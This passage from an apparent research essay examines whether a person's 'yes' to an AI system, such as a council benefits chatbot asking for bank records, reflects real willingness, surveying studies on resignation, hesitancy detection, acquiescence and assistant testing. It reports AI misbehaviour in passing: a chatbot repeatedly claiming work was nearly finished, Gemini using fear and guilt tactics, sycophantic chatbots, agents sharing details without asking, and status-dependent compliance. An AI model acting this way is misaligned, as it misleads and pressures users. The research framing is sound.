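The 22% is hard to interpret. A user may have felt that the chatbot was flattering her, or that the company had designed it to keep her talking. She may also have noticed the manipulation and resisted it, in which case she is in less danger than someone who never noticed. The question doesn't measure how many people agreed to something they didn't want.

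People felt more positive about AI than these worries suggest. When they thought about AI, 23% said they always or very often felt empowered, compared with 9% who felt threatened and 5% who felt useless. But chatbot users can usually leave, as half of them had. Respondents weren't asked how they would feel about a chatbot that handled their rent.

### Wanting privacy and agreeing anyway

Research on privacy gives stronger evidence that people feel powerless, though mostly toward companies. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) defines digital resignation as wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to. For example, someone who doesn't want an app to track her may tap "accept" because she assumes it will track her anyway.

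She believes that refusing is futile, so her yes is unreliable. She still wants what she can't have, and would probably refuse if she came to believe that the company would honour a refusal.

Draper and Turow regard resignation as a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it. If they are right, a company that helped to produce a customer's sense of futility can hardly claim not to know about it. That matters to the dispute about whether consent fails only when somebody does wrong.

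In *From Neglect to Resignation*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how this attitude develops. They recruited 31 smartphone users in China, partly through their own contacts, and interviewed them in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. Twenty-five people completed all four interviews, and 20 of them followed roughly the same path.

In 2014, most participants saw permission requests as part of using an app. They reasoned that a messaging app needed access to their photos to send one. Over the next six years, they noticed that advertisements matched what they had just been looking at, and that apps they hadn't opened were using the microphone or photo library. Many turned off permissions, deleted their search history or stopped "liking" videos. By 2023, with AI spreading through their phones, most had concluded that none of this made much difference. One participant called data access reasonable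 in 2014, was turning off important permissions in 2020, and by 2023 said, "now I basically do nothing". Another had begun typing some questions instead of speaking them so that AI would learn less, but soon gave up because sending one fewer voice message hardly seemed to matter.

Of the other five, three were still protecting themselves in 2023. One of these had given a banking app a verification code in 2014, despite not wanting to, because it was the only way to withdraw money. Nine years later, that person was turning permissions on and off every day and felt close to breaking down from the effort. A fourth had thought from the start that the problem couldn't be solved. The fifth did not care about privacy at any interview, and had needed to be visible online to find clients, first as a sex worker and later as a cleaner.

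If an app asked all 25 for access to their contacts, most might well tap "allow". The person who never cared would apparently mean it, though someone whose living depends on being visible may not have had much chance to care. The resigned majority would be agreeing to something they still disliked. Anyone who needed the app to get at their money would be agreeing because refusing would cut them off from it. Meng and colleagues recorded what people said, not what they tapped, so we can't tell from the study how many people agreed for each reason.

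Their findings also complicate the case for making refusal easier. Indicators and access logs showed people what their phones were doing but gave them no effective way to stop it, and Meng and colleagues think this kind of openness can deepen feelings of helplessness. If a council listed every record its system had read but didn't let the claimant withdraw any, she might conclude that refusing was pointless.

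How far this applies outside China is uncertain. A few Chinese apps combine messaging, payments, transport and proof of identity, so they are very hard to leave, and Meng and colleagues think this made people feel more powerless. But a housing claimant who can deal with only one council is in much the same position. The last interviews were in 2023, so people were talking about phones, platforms and early AI features, and hardly any could have been describing an assistant that reads bank records and files claims.

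Feeling powerless doesn't always lead people to give up. Privacy cynicism is a mixture of distrust and powerlessness that makes protecting oneself seem pointless. In a study of it in Germany, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, internet users felt "quite powerless and distrustful" but were not widely resigned. *Between Perceived Fairness and Resignation* (Liang and Lutz, 2026) has since extended this research to generative AI, examining cynicism alongside how much people disclose about themselves. The connection matters because a person who tells a chatbot everything may trust it completely, or may believe that the company already knows.

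### Resignation about the future

Some people feel powerless toward AI as a whole, not just toward the companies that hold their data. In *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026) call this AI resignation, by which they mean a sense of having little power to shape the future that arises when AI is everywhere and everyone describes its advance as inevitable. They developed the idea from workshops in 2024 and 2025 with German school students aged 15 to 18.

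Enthusiasm and helplessness can go together. Students found ChatGPT useful for schoolwork, but one thought they were all "just getting dumber". They set limits on their screen time, then switched the limits off and blamed themselves. One student had always wanted to be an architect but was no longer sure, because they thought AI would probably be able to do the job soon.

Siebold and colleagues argue that this mood helps the companies that benefit from AI. People who think AI is unstoppable keep using systems they distrust and don't ask politicians to restrain them, which makes AI look even more unstoppable. The argument is plausible, but the study is mainly theoretical and doesn't report how many students felt this way. The workshops also covered data protection and popular stories about AI, which may have prompted some of the gloom.

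The would-be architect may give ChatGPT orders without hesitation, since the student's problem isn't with any particular assistant. A kinder or more carefully worded chatbot would not improve the student's career prospects. Still, someone who has concluded that AI will take over whatever people want to do may see little point in objecting when a school or council asks permission to use it. Siebold and colleagues describe people accepting opaque automated decisions with this kind of resignation, though they didn't test whether resigned students agree to more than others do.

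### People who feel more capable

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Participants recorded their use of AI in video diaries, and researchers then interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours. Participants most commonly said that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives.

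Many put up with serious mistakes for this reason. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, the chatbot failed and she had to do everything herself. She kept using it because she thought it had helped her, including to leave a religious cult, much more than it had let her down. Another participant said his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

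People with unstable lives reported the largest gains and used AI for more of their problems, including grief, health and trouble at work. This suggests that people in difficulty do not necessarily feel powerless toward an assistant, and some may see it as their only ally.

Confidence seemed to matter more for deference. Participants who doubted themselves tended to defer to AI and blame themselves when it went wrong. One woman kept having ChatGPT revise her work emails because she assumed its versions were better than anything she could write. By contrast, a confident salesman switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck.

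Google funded the study and employed several of its authors. The researchers recruited only daily users, so they would have missed anyone who had tried a chatbot, felt worse and stopped. They measured how capable people felt, not how capable they were, and Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory. Similarly, users in the Claude study liked conversations that some of them later regretted.

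Even these enthusiasts rarely felt that AI gave them more power over governments, the job market or the technology itself. A German actor who used AI every day could control her chatbot well enough, but described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

A British survey found the same combination on a larger scale. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of 2,055 adults deliberately limited their use of AI, most often because of worries about privacy and security. These people presumably felt they had some choice about using it. But 70% of those surveyed also thought exposure to AI would be difficult or impossible to avoid. Since the two figures add up to 112%, at least 12% must both limit their own use and think they would struggle to avoid exposure to AI.

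A housing claimant may refuse to have a chatbot on her phone and still write "ok, whatever you need" to the council's chatbot, because she can't choose who assesses her claim. Her general attitude to AI would then be a poor guide to what she means when she agrees. Asking what she prefers before recommending anything can reduce deference, but it would do little for her if she believes the council will get her records anyway.

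An AI system can sometimes make people less powerless toward an institution. One of Beacock and colleagues' participants in Singapore was looking for support for his autistic son and didn't know what to ask. He used AI to learn about the subject so he could judge whether the clinicians knew what they were doing, and said he no longer felt out of control. Before replying to the council's chatbot, the claimant could ask one of her own whether housing benefit really requires bank statements. She would need to check the answer, since the chatbot might get the rules wrong, but her questions wouldn't be recorded on her claim.

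## Whether unreliable agreement can be recognised

If a claimant's general attitude to AI is a poor guide to what she means by "ok, whatever you need", a system needs some other sign before it discounts her agreement. People who favour discounting think reluctance often shows in what someone writes or in her situation. People who would take her at her word expect the system to find reluctance that isn't there.

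### Refusing without saying no

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk, have found that people usually accept an invitation immediately and simply, often before the other person has stopped speaking, but rarely refuse one with just a "no". According to Kitzinger and Frith's *Just Say No?* (1999), a refusal usually includes a delay, a hedge such as "well", something to soften the refusal, and an excuse. In one recording, a man invites a woman to dinner on Saturday. She pauses for 0.4 seconds and says, "Well, it'd be great but we promised Carol already."

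People can also take a weak yes as a no. In another recording, someone asks a friend to phone a man that night, the friend says "yeah", and after a short silence the first speaker begs, "Please". A silence of just two-tenths of a second after a request can make the asker expect a refusal.

Kitzinger and Frith criticised date rape prevention programmes that taught young women to "just say no". In their focus groups, 58 female students described a bare no as rude or foolish and explained the gentler refusals they used instead. Kitzinger and Frith argue that men understand such refusals in other situations, so a man who claims not to understand them in bed is making an excuse. By the same argument, if a claimant wrote "I suppose so, if you really have to", a council couldn't defend reading her records on the ground that she never said no.

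But the recordings show only how listeners react. Kitzinger and Frith acknowledge that analysts can't know what a speaker wanted, so the friend who said "yeah" may have been willing to phone. The recorded requests were also mostly invitations and small favours, which people can decline without losing much. Someone afraid to refuse has a reason to leave out the pause and the hedge.

### What survives in typed chat

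Typing removes tone of voice and makes pauses hard to interpret. The system can record that a reply took 40 seconds, but the claimant may have spent them reading the request carefully or answering the door. Hedges and excuses can still appear in text, but only if she writes enough to include them. "Ok, whatever you need" contains neither, though "whatever" could be a sign of resignation.

Research on detecting hesitancy gives some idea of how much words alone can show. *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (González-González, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,427 videos in which 300 people in Canada answered questions such as what they enjoy doing but wish they could stop. Trained experts marked which videos showed ambivalence or hesitancy. When three experts judged the same small sample, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where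 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they disagreed fairly often even though they could see faces and hear voices.

*Conflict-Aware Multimodal Fusion for Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) reports that software looking for ambivalence and hesitancy in recorded speech scored 0.737 from transcripts alone, 0.534 from video and 0.523 from audio, where 1 would mean no mistakes. Combining all three raised the score only to 0.746, so the words carried most of the information the software could use. This is encouraging for typed chat, but the videos averaged 27 seconds of speech, which contains far more words than a four-word typed reply.

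*Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention* (Gu, Luo and Guo, 2026) describes a detector that used transcripts and sound. It correctly flagged 258 of 318 hesitant videos (81%) and wrongly flagged 86 of the 207 others (42%). If it did equally well on the earlier example of 1,000 claimants, of whom 900 are willing, it would flag about 81 of the 100 unwilling claimants and 374 of the willing ones. More than four in five of the people it flagged would therefore have agreed willingly.

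Even that may be optimistic. *CF-Net* (2026) notes that the system with the best published score on one part of the dataset, 0.830, scored only 0.714 on another. The people in these videos also weren't agreeing to anything. A man who can't decide whether to give up crisps is hesitant in a different way from a woman who wants to refuse the council but doesn't dare.

### Saying yes to the police

Australian courts have had to deal for decades with gratuitous concurrence, which the linguist Eades (2016) describes in *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use* as saying yes to a question whether or not one agrees with it or even understands it. Since the mid-1800s, observers have reported a strong tendency toward it among Aboriginal people in interviews. A suspect who answers yes to "You were there, weren't you?" may be confessing or only trying to get through an exchange with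 someone in authority.

Pauses are also hard to interpret. In many Western societies, people take a silence of more than about a second in an interview as a sign that the speaker has nothing to say or is inventing an answer. Eades explains that in much Aboriginal conversation, silence is a normal and productive part of talking. Software that treated slow replies as reluctant would therefore misinterpret many people's answers.

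The Australian Law Reform Commission's *The Need for Special Protection of Aboriginal Suspects* reports that few Aboriginal suspects used their right to silence or had more than a slight understanding of their rights. In *R v Anunga* (1976), Justice Forster of the Northern Territory set out guidelines for police questioning Aboriginal suspects. Under these guidelines, officers should ask the suspect to explain the caution in his own words instead of asking whether he understands it. They should also avoid questions that suggest an answer, and look for other evidence even after a confession. Eades argues in *Communicating the Right to Silence to Aboriginal Suspects* that *Western Australia v Gibson* (2014) exposed serious consequences of failing to follow the guidelines.

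An officer can follow guidance that changes the questions without working out which yeses are false. A housing system could also change its questions, by asking a claimant what she thinks will happen if she doesn't share her statements. She couldn't answer that with a yes, and from a reply such as "you'll close my claim" the system would learn which belief to correct.

Courts have found it much harder to decide whether a particular person's agreement is unreliable. *Stack v WA* (2004) concerned an 18-year-old Aboriginal witness from Perth. The trial judge had stopped lawyers from asking him leading questions and had warned the jury about gratuitous concurrence. The appeal judges noted that he lived in a suburb, had stayed at school until halfway through Year 10 and spoke no Aboriginal language. Two of them also cited passages in which he had disagreed with the lawyer questioning him. The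 court held, by two to one, that the trial judge should have allowed the leading questions.

Eades thinks these facts about his life settled little, and that it would have been more useful to know how much of his social life he had spent with other Aboriginal people. A transcript in which someone sometimes disagrees also doesn't show that he meant every yes. The dissenting judge deferred to the trial judge, who had at least seen and heard the witness. An official reading a claimant's chat, like the appeal court, has only the text to go on.

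### Asking a question and its opposite

Researchers who interview people with intellectual disabilities have a simple check for acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes regardless of the question. They ask the same person opposite questions at different points in the interview, such as whether she is usually happy and whether she is usually sad. When Carol Sigelman and colleagues did this for *When in Doubt, Say Yes* (1981), many people said yes to both.

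Suppose the housing system asks 100 claimants "May I read your bank statements?" and later "Would you rather keep your bank statements private?" Eighty say yes to the first question and 40 to the second. If nobody says no to both, those 120 yeses mean that 20 people said yes twice. Of the other 80, 60 seem willing to share their statements and 20 don't. The council can identify the 20 claimants who acquiesced, but it still doesn't know whether they want their statements read.

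The check doesn't detect fear, because a frightened claimant who is paying attention will say yes to the first question and no to the second, just as a willing one would. Contradictory answers can also come from confusion rather than submission. W. M. L. Finlay and Evanthia Lyons argued in a 2002 review that people with intellectual disabilities often acquiesce because the question is too complicated, which is a reason to rewrite the question. Mark Rapley and Charles Antaki, who analysed recorded interviews in 1996, found that interviewers sometimes caused the inconsistency themselves by pressing for a different answer after the person had already given a good one.

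### Scales for compliance and coercion

The forensic psychologist Gísli Guðjónsson, who studied false confessions, published the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale in 1989. People mark 20 statements about themselves as true or false, covering tendencies such as giving in under pressure, feeling uneasy around authority and wanting to please. He distinguished compliance from suggestibility. A suggestible suspect comes to believe what the police tell him, while a compliant one goes along with it but privately disagrees.

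A score on this scale describes how someone usually behaves, so it can't show what she meant on one occasion. A claimant who gives in to everybody may still be happy for the council to see her statements, and one who is usually stubborn may give in for the first time because her rent is due. Giving the council the scores would also be dangerous, because they would show which claimants are easiest to pressure.

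The MacArthur Admission Experience Survey is more relevant because it is about a particular occasion. Psychiatric patients use it to describe how they came to be in hospital. The short form has 16 items, according to *Satisfaction and Perceived Coercion in Voluntary Hospitalisations*. Most are true-or-false statements about whether the patient felt free to choose, whether anyone threatened or forced her, and whether she had a chance to give her opinion.

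The MacArthur researchers found that a significant minority of legally voluntary patients felt coerced, and that a significant minority of legally committed patients believed they had chosen to come. Other research also shows that a signature can be misleading. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a study in which nearly a third of voluntary patients reported coercive measures during their stay, and 38% said they had been violated as a person. About a third of patients who receive electroconvulsive therapy feel they were coerced into it.

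The council could adapt the survey and give it to people after deciding their claims, but it should not treat later approval as proof that they had felt free. About half of the MacArthur patients who at first said they did not need to be in hospital later changed their minds, but the patients' sense of having been coerced stayed nearly the same.

### A list experiment

Surveys like this work only if people answer honestly, and a claimant who was afraid to refuse the council may also be afraid to admit that to it. A list experiment partly hides her answer, because she reports only how many statements on a list are true of her.

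Suppose the council randomly divides 1,000 past claimants into two groups of 500. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person says how many are true of them, but not which. The second group sees the same four and a fifth, "I would have refused to share my bank records if refusing had been safe." The average count is 1.9 in the first group and 2.5 in the second. Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should add about the same amount in both. The extra 0.6 comes from the fifth statement, so about 60% of claimants would have refused. If only 20% of a third group admit this when the council asks them directly, most of the reluctant claimants are hiding their reluctance out of fear or politeness.

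But the council can't tell who the 60% are. A woman who answers "three" might agree with three harmless statements, or with two harmless ones and the fifth. Only an answer of five or zero would reveal whether she agrees with the fifth, and researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people give either answer. This uncertainty about individuals makes it safe to be honest.

It also makes the estimate imprecise. With a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of about 1), the margin of error here is roughly 12 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 72%. With 50 people in each group, the margin would be nearly 40 points, making the result almost useless.

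The technique is suited to measuring the gap between public and private preferences that Kuran described, but it doesn't always find one. Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues used it in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* and estimated that about 80% of people supported Putin, within ten percentage points of the share who said so openly. A council that used it might similarly find that most of its claimants meant it when they agreed.

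### Whether language models notice

A language model can at least read everything a claimant has written, including remarks unrelated to consent. Recent tests of how models respond to distress suggest that some are much better than others at connecting such remarks.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, wrote nine scenarios with three community mental health support workers. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each scenario has two versions, one with all five signs in a single message at the end and one with the signs spread over 21 turns, so that the user might mention sleeping badly while asking what to cook. The support workers decided how strongly an assistant should respond, and they almost never expected a weaker response when the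 signs were spread out.

| | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

When the signs of distress were spread out, GPT-5.5 suggested support at least gently in 71% of conversations, but the support workers usually thought a gentle suggestion was too weak. Grok 4.3 ignored the distress in 57% of conversations, compared with 1% when the signs came together. Peart and colleagues ran these tests in June and July 2026 with the models' reasoning switched off, so newer models, or the same ones with reasoning on, may do better.

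A system may also notice a person's distress and still respond badly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, using criteria that clinicians had written or revised. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, and the best met 93.3%. But in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met all of these criteria, it left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. In the housing claim, a system would fail in the same way if it remarked on how worried the claimant sounded and then read her bank records anyway.

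Every conversation in that test involved a crisis, so a model that labelled every conversation a crisis would have done very well. Models do overestimate distress. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), two models confidently rated a post as at least moderately distressed after its writer used the phrase "I feel like a mutilated victory". Models can also miss distress. One model detected none in a post that mentioned self-harm, because it misread the post as a routine question about benefits.

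Indirect refusals are closer to a reluctant yes, but the evidence on them is older. In *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025), most models understood indirect remarks less well than direct ones, by 32 percentage points on average. Claude 3 Opus, the best of them, did slightly better on the indirect ones. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) found that AI systems responded differently to the same account of coercive control depending on the language in which a woman described it.

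Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can tell reluctant agreement from willing agreement when the model itself made the request. People in distress often want the listener to notice their distress, whereas a frightened claimant may try to hide her reluctance from the system that is checking for it.

### False signs and hidden ones

Many willing people sound reluctant in writing. A polite claimant may put "if that's all right" into every message. Someone using a second language may rely on short stock phrases, and someone with dyslexia or a sore wrist may type "k". If the system treats such messages as signs of reluctance, it will misjudge some groups far more often than others and make them wait longer for their money.

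The opposite error, mistaking unreliable agreement for sincere agreement, is harder to catch. "Yes of course, happy to help!" might come from a contented claimant or from one who thinks enthusiasm will improve her chances. Once people know that the system looks for hesitation, more of them will feign enthusiasm. A claimant who needs the money by Friday will soon learn not to hedge if hedging leads to extra questions and a later payment.

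Her past behaviour can help the system interpret her words. A hedge may mean something if she is usually blunt, but it means little if she hedges in every message. González-González and colleagues encouraged their experts to watch a person's other videos for this reason when a case was unclear. It would also help to know whether she had freely sent the same statements for an earlier claim, or had approved a dozen requests in a row, including one that made no sense. Facts about the groups she belongs to are much weaker evidence, as the judges' use of suburb and schooling in *Stack* illustrates. To learn more about her history, the system would have to collect more of her data, and her agreement to that might also be unreliable.

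Her situation is easier to establish. Before asking her for anything, the council can find out whether the claim is still undecided, whether refusing would delay it, whether she has another way to prove her income, and who benefits if she agrees. She can't fake any of this. People's situations also strongly affect what they do, as Milgram's experiments showed. Officials should check these facts one by one, since observers tend to underestimate pressure.

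In the earlier invented example, someone who said yes had a 90% chance of being willing if she felt free to refuse, and a 52% chance if she was under pressure. Suppose the system also has a detector that identifies reluctance in typed messages as accurately as Gu and colleagues' detector identified hesitancy in speech.

| Chance that someone who says yes is willing | Detector finds no reluctance | Detector finds reluctance |
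|---|---|---|
| Asked freely | 97% | 83% |
| Asked under pressure | 77% | 36% |

A reluctant-sounding yes from someone who felt free to refuse is still better evidence than an untroubled yes from someone under pressure. The detector seems useful in the second row, but only if frightened people show their reluctance as openly as the people in the videos did. If fear led them to hide half of what the detector would otherwise catch, it would flag about 41% of the unwilling claimants and 42% of the willing ones. The chance under pressure would then stay at about 52% whether or not the detector flagged someone.

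The situation is probably the best guide to how much to trust a claimant's agreement, but many claimants share the same situation, so it can't show which of them are willing. The council also doesn't know everything about it. A claimant may have payslips, plenty of time and a true assurance that she can refuse, while her partner stands behind her and tells her what to type. In that case only her words could reveal the problem, perhaps through a sudden change of style or a phrase like "he says it's fine". Such signs should make the system more doubtful, but a cheerful tone shouldn't remove the doubt that arises when refusing could harm her, because a frightened person has good reason to sound cheerful.

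## How to test an assistant's handling of doubtful agreement

If a frightened claimant can sound cheerful, nobody can tell from a transcript alone whether the assistant should have acted on her yes. Researchers testing the assistant have to find out what she wanted without relying on what she told it. They can then count how often it wrongly acts because an unwilling person said yes, and how often it wrongly holds back when the person meant it.

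### Counting both errors

In the earlier example of 200 claimants under pressure, 99 of the 100 willing claimants say yes, and so do 90 of the 100 unwilling ones. One assistant acts on every yes, and another acts on none. A third asks a follow-up question and finds out that 60 of the 90 are unwilling, but it also wrongly fails to act for 10 of the 99 who are willing.

| | Acts on every yes | Acts on no yes | Asks a follow-up question |
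|---|---|---|---|
| Acts carried out | 189 | 0 | 119 |
| Unwanted acts | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| Share of acts that are unwanted | 48% | none | 25% |
| Wrongly doubted yeses | 0 | 99 | 10 |

A developer needs to report both how often the assistant does things people didn't want and how often it wrongly doubts sincere agreement, because an assistant could get a perfect score on the first measure by helping nobody and on the second by obeying everybody.

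The share of acts that are unwanted also depends on how many people in the test are willing. If 180 of the 200 claimants were willing, the assistant that acts on every yes would carry out about 196 acts, of which 18 (9%) would be unwanted. This assistant checks nothing, yet its 9% looks much better than the 25% for the assistant with the follow-up question. Researchers should therefore also report each error as a share of the people it could affect. The assistant with the follow-up question acts against the wishes of 30 of the 90 unwilling people who say yes (33%) and stops 10 of the 99 willing ones (10%).

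After the follow-up, a person whose yes the assistant acts on has a 75% chance of being willing. That meets the earlier threshold for copying an address (20%) but not the one for passing on five years of transactions (90%), so a test needs both trivial and serious requests. It also needs the 11 people who said no, because an assistant could avoid both errors most of the time and still badger anyone who refuses.

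### Simulated users with a hidden wish

The easiest way to know what claimants want is to simulate them. Designers can give each simulated claimant a wish, a consequence for refusing, and a belief about whether the council would respect a refusal, and hide all three from the assistant. They can then build four cases from one claim by making the claimant willing or unwilling, and refusing safe or harmful to her. The unwilling claimant refuses when it is safe and agrees when it isn't, which tests how the assistant handles agreement that doesn't reflect what she wants. The willing claimant agrees both times, which shows how the assistant's caution disadvantages her. Only the pressure differs within each matched pair, so any change in what the assistant does must be due to that pressure.

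Most of what such a test needs already exists in *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), which tests agents that book things for a scripted user through a scripted website. Each of its 192 situations has a plain version and nine variants that change one thing, such as a form that requests unnecessary personal details. Liu fixes the correct outcome in advance and counts unnecessary questions separately from success. The separate count matters because a simple program that asks before every step gets everything right but asks 2.12 unnecessary questions per task.

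Liu tested 17 language models, whose success rates ranged from 2% to 82%. The more successful models tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, partly because the smallest models kept repeating themselves. In 22% of the plain cases, the agent shared a detail that the user had told it to ask about first.

Liu's simulated user always answers truthfully, so every yes is sincere. Designers could change one rule so that an unwilling user consents whenever refusing seems risky. The program that asks before every step would then no longer get everything right, because some of the yeses it received would be insincere.

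This design is weak because the designers' assumptions largely determine the result. If they assume that 60 of the 90 unwilling claimants admit their reluctance when the assistant asks again, the follow-up question looks very useful. If they assume that only 10 do, 80 of 169 acts (47%) are still unwanted, and the question hardly seems worth asking. Finding out which number is closer to the truth requires testing with real people.

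### Whether language models can play frightened people

Designers could have a language model play the claimant instead of scripting her replies. An early experiment made this look promising. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had a GPT model write what each of 100 named participants did at every stage of Milgram's procedure. Seventy-five continued to the maximum shock, compared with 26 of 40 real people in an early version where the learner pounded on the wall, a difference that chance could explain.

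The model's training data almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's experiment, though, so the model may simply have reproduced his result. Aher and colleagues wrote a new obedience scenario to address this. They also found that some later models simulated implausibly well-informed people, most of whom knew the exact melting point of aluminium. A simulated claimant who knew the benefit rules that well would never wrongly believe that refusing would make her claim fail.

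More recent work suggests that a model's conformity can depend on whether the prompt names the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which about a third of people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. One model, gpt-oss-120B, never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task, but followed it 83.3% of the time when the prompt said that this was a replication of Asch. Two other models almost never conformed under either prompt.

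Bose also told models that they were warm, cooperative and valued group harmony. When the experiment was named, one of the two models that had earlier resisted conforming did so in 46% of trials on the textbook task, but in only 4% when the task used invented symbols instead of lines. A designer who tells a model to play an anxious claimant might similarly get behavior that the model learned from familiar stories and that breaks down in an unfamiliar situation.

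Some evidence suggests that status affects models, but the effects are small. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) paired AI agents in unequal roles, such as a school principal and a teacher, and had one agent make requests that models are supposed to refuse. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of them when the requester had the higher status and 5.2% when the requester had the lower status. In each model family compared, the larger model showed a smaller gap.

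Vijjini told Science News (*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*) that the models are copying the dynamics of real conversations. That may be true, but the experiment had no human participants to compare them with. The requests, which included one for a dirty joke, test a model's training to refuse as much as its deference. We can't infer from a gap of two percentage points how often a model playing a tenant would give in to a council.

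Models also seem to be worst at reproducing interactions, where the size of one effect depends on something else, and these are the results that matter most here. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, often exaggerating them, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. In the example of 200 claimants, pressure raises the share of people who say yes by 80 percentage points among the unwilling but by only four among the willing. A simulation that got this interaction wrong would be little use for testing how an assistant handles pressure.

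The most direct comparison of simulated and real users is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which 451 people and 31 simulated users carried out the same customer-service tasks. On a 0 to 100 scale of human likeness, the best simulator scored 76.0, and people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and seldom pushed back when the assistant made a mistake, so assistants appeared more successful than they were with people. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

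Other researchers report similar findings. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which models playing users were predictable and cooperative. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) finds that 24 simulators failed to match the range of real users' behaviour in coding and writing tasks. A cooperative simulated claimant would probably admit her reluctance as soon as the assistant asked again, which would make the follow-up question seem more effective than it is.

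Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, recommend checking models against human responses for every new use. Until someone has done this for reluctant agreement, simulated users are better for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. An assistant that ignores a rent deadline it can see has still failed when the tenant is simulated.

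### A human study with a private channel

Researchers could also use the experiment proposed earlier, in which people say privately what they want, to compare assistants.

Each participant might start with a £10 bonus. An assistant asks to read a month of their bank transactions, and for half of the participants it also decides whether they keep the bonus. On a separate page that the assistant can't access, participants say whether they want to share the transactions. To encourage honesty, the researchers promise that in one case in ten, chosen at random, this private answer will decide whether the assistant can read the transactions, and the participant will keep the bonus either way. Lying on that page could therefore expose transactions a participant wanted to keep private, with no benefit to them.

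The researchers would randomly assign people to assistants that act on every yes, discount some yeses, or offer payslips as an alternative, and then compare each assistant's actions with the participants' private answers. The software could record what it would have opened and then stop, so nobody would need to read any transactions. Half of the participants should give their private answer before the conversation and half afterwards, because people who answer first may feel bound by what they wrote, while those who answer afterwards may persuade themselves that they didn't mind.

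At least one study has already made people believe that their own money was at stake. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemini 3 Pro influenced 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the part about public policy, American participants thought they could donate some of a $3 bonus to a charity. The researchers later told them the charity was fictitious.

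Their results also show why researchers can't judge a model's influence just by counting manipulative phrases. The model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its policy messages when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Yet there was no detectable difference in how much the two versions changed people's views or actions on policy. By the same reasoning, a polite request for bank records could put as much pressure on a claimant as a blunt one.

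Questionnaires about trust are no substitute either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Participants trusted the chatbot slightly less when warned that it might agree with them even if they were wrong, but the warning did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A claimant could likewise tell researchers that she distrusts the council's software and still do whatever it suggests.

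The private-channel study's main weakness is still its small stakes. Participants could also be less anxious during the conversation because they know their private answer might count, so the study would probably underestimate unwilling agreement even more.

### Audits of systems in use

Once a council is using the system, auditors can study claimants who have something real to lose, and look for those who withdraw their permission, complain or express regret. But a claimant who was too afraid to refuse may also be too afraid to withdraw. If 10 of the 30 unwilling people in the example withdraw, and two willing people change their minds, auditors will see 12 reversals in 119 acts. They might conclude that about 10% of the acts were unwanted, when the true figure is 25%. If the council made withdrawal difficult, auditors would see fewer reversals and underestimate the problem even more.

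People may also fail to withdraw because they never found out what the system did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, reports that how closely they watched an AI agent depended partly on trust, time and fatigue. They also wanted to be able to work out afterwards what the agent had done. If even software practitioners watch less closely when tired, a claimant is unlikely to examine a list of every record the system has read.

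Approval ratings could easily mislead auditors, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave thumbs-up at a higher than average rate to conversations with more potential for harm. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) similarly reports that the assistants users approve of may differ from those that stay reliable when users push back.

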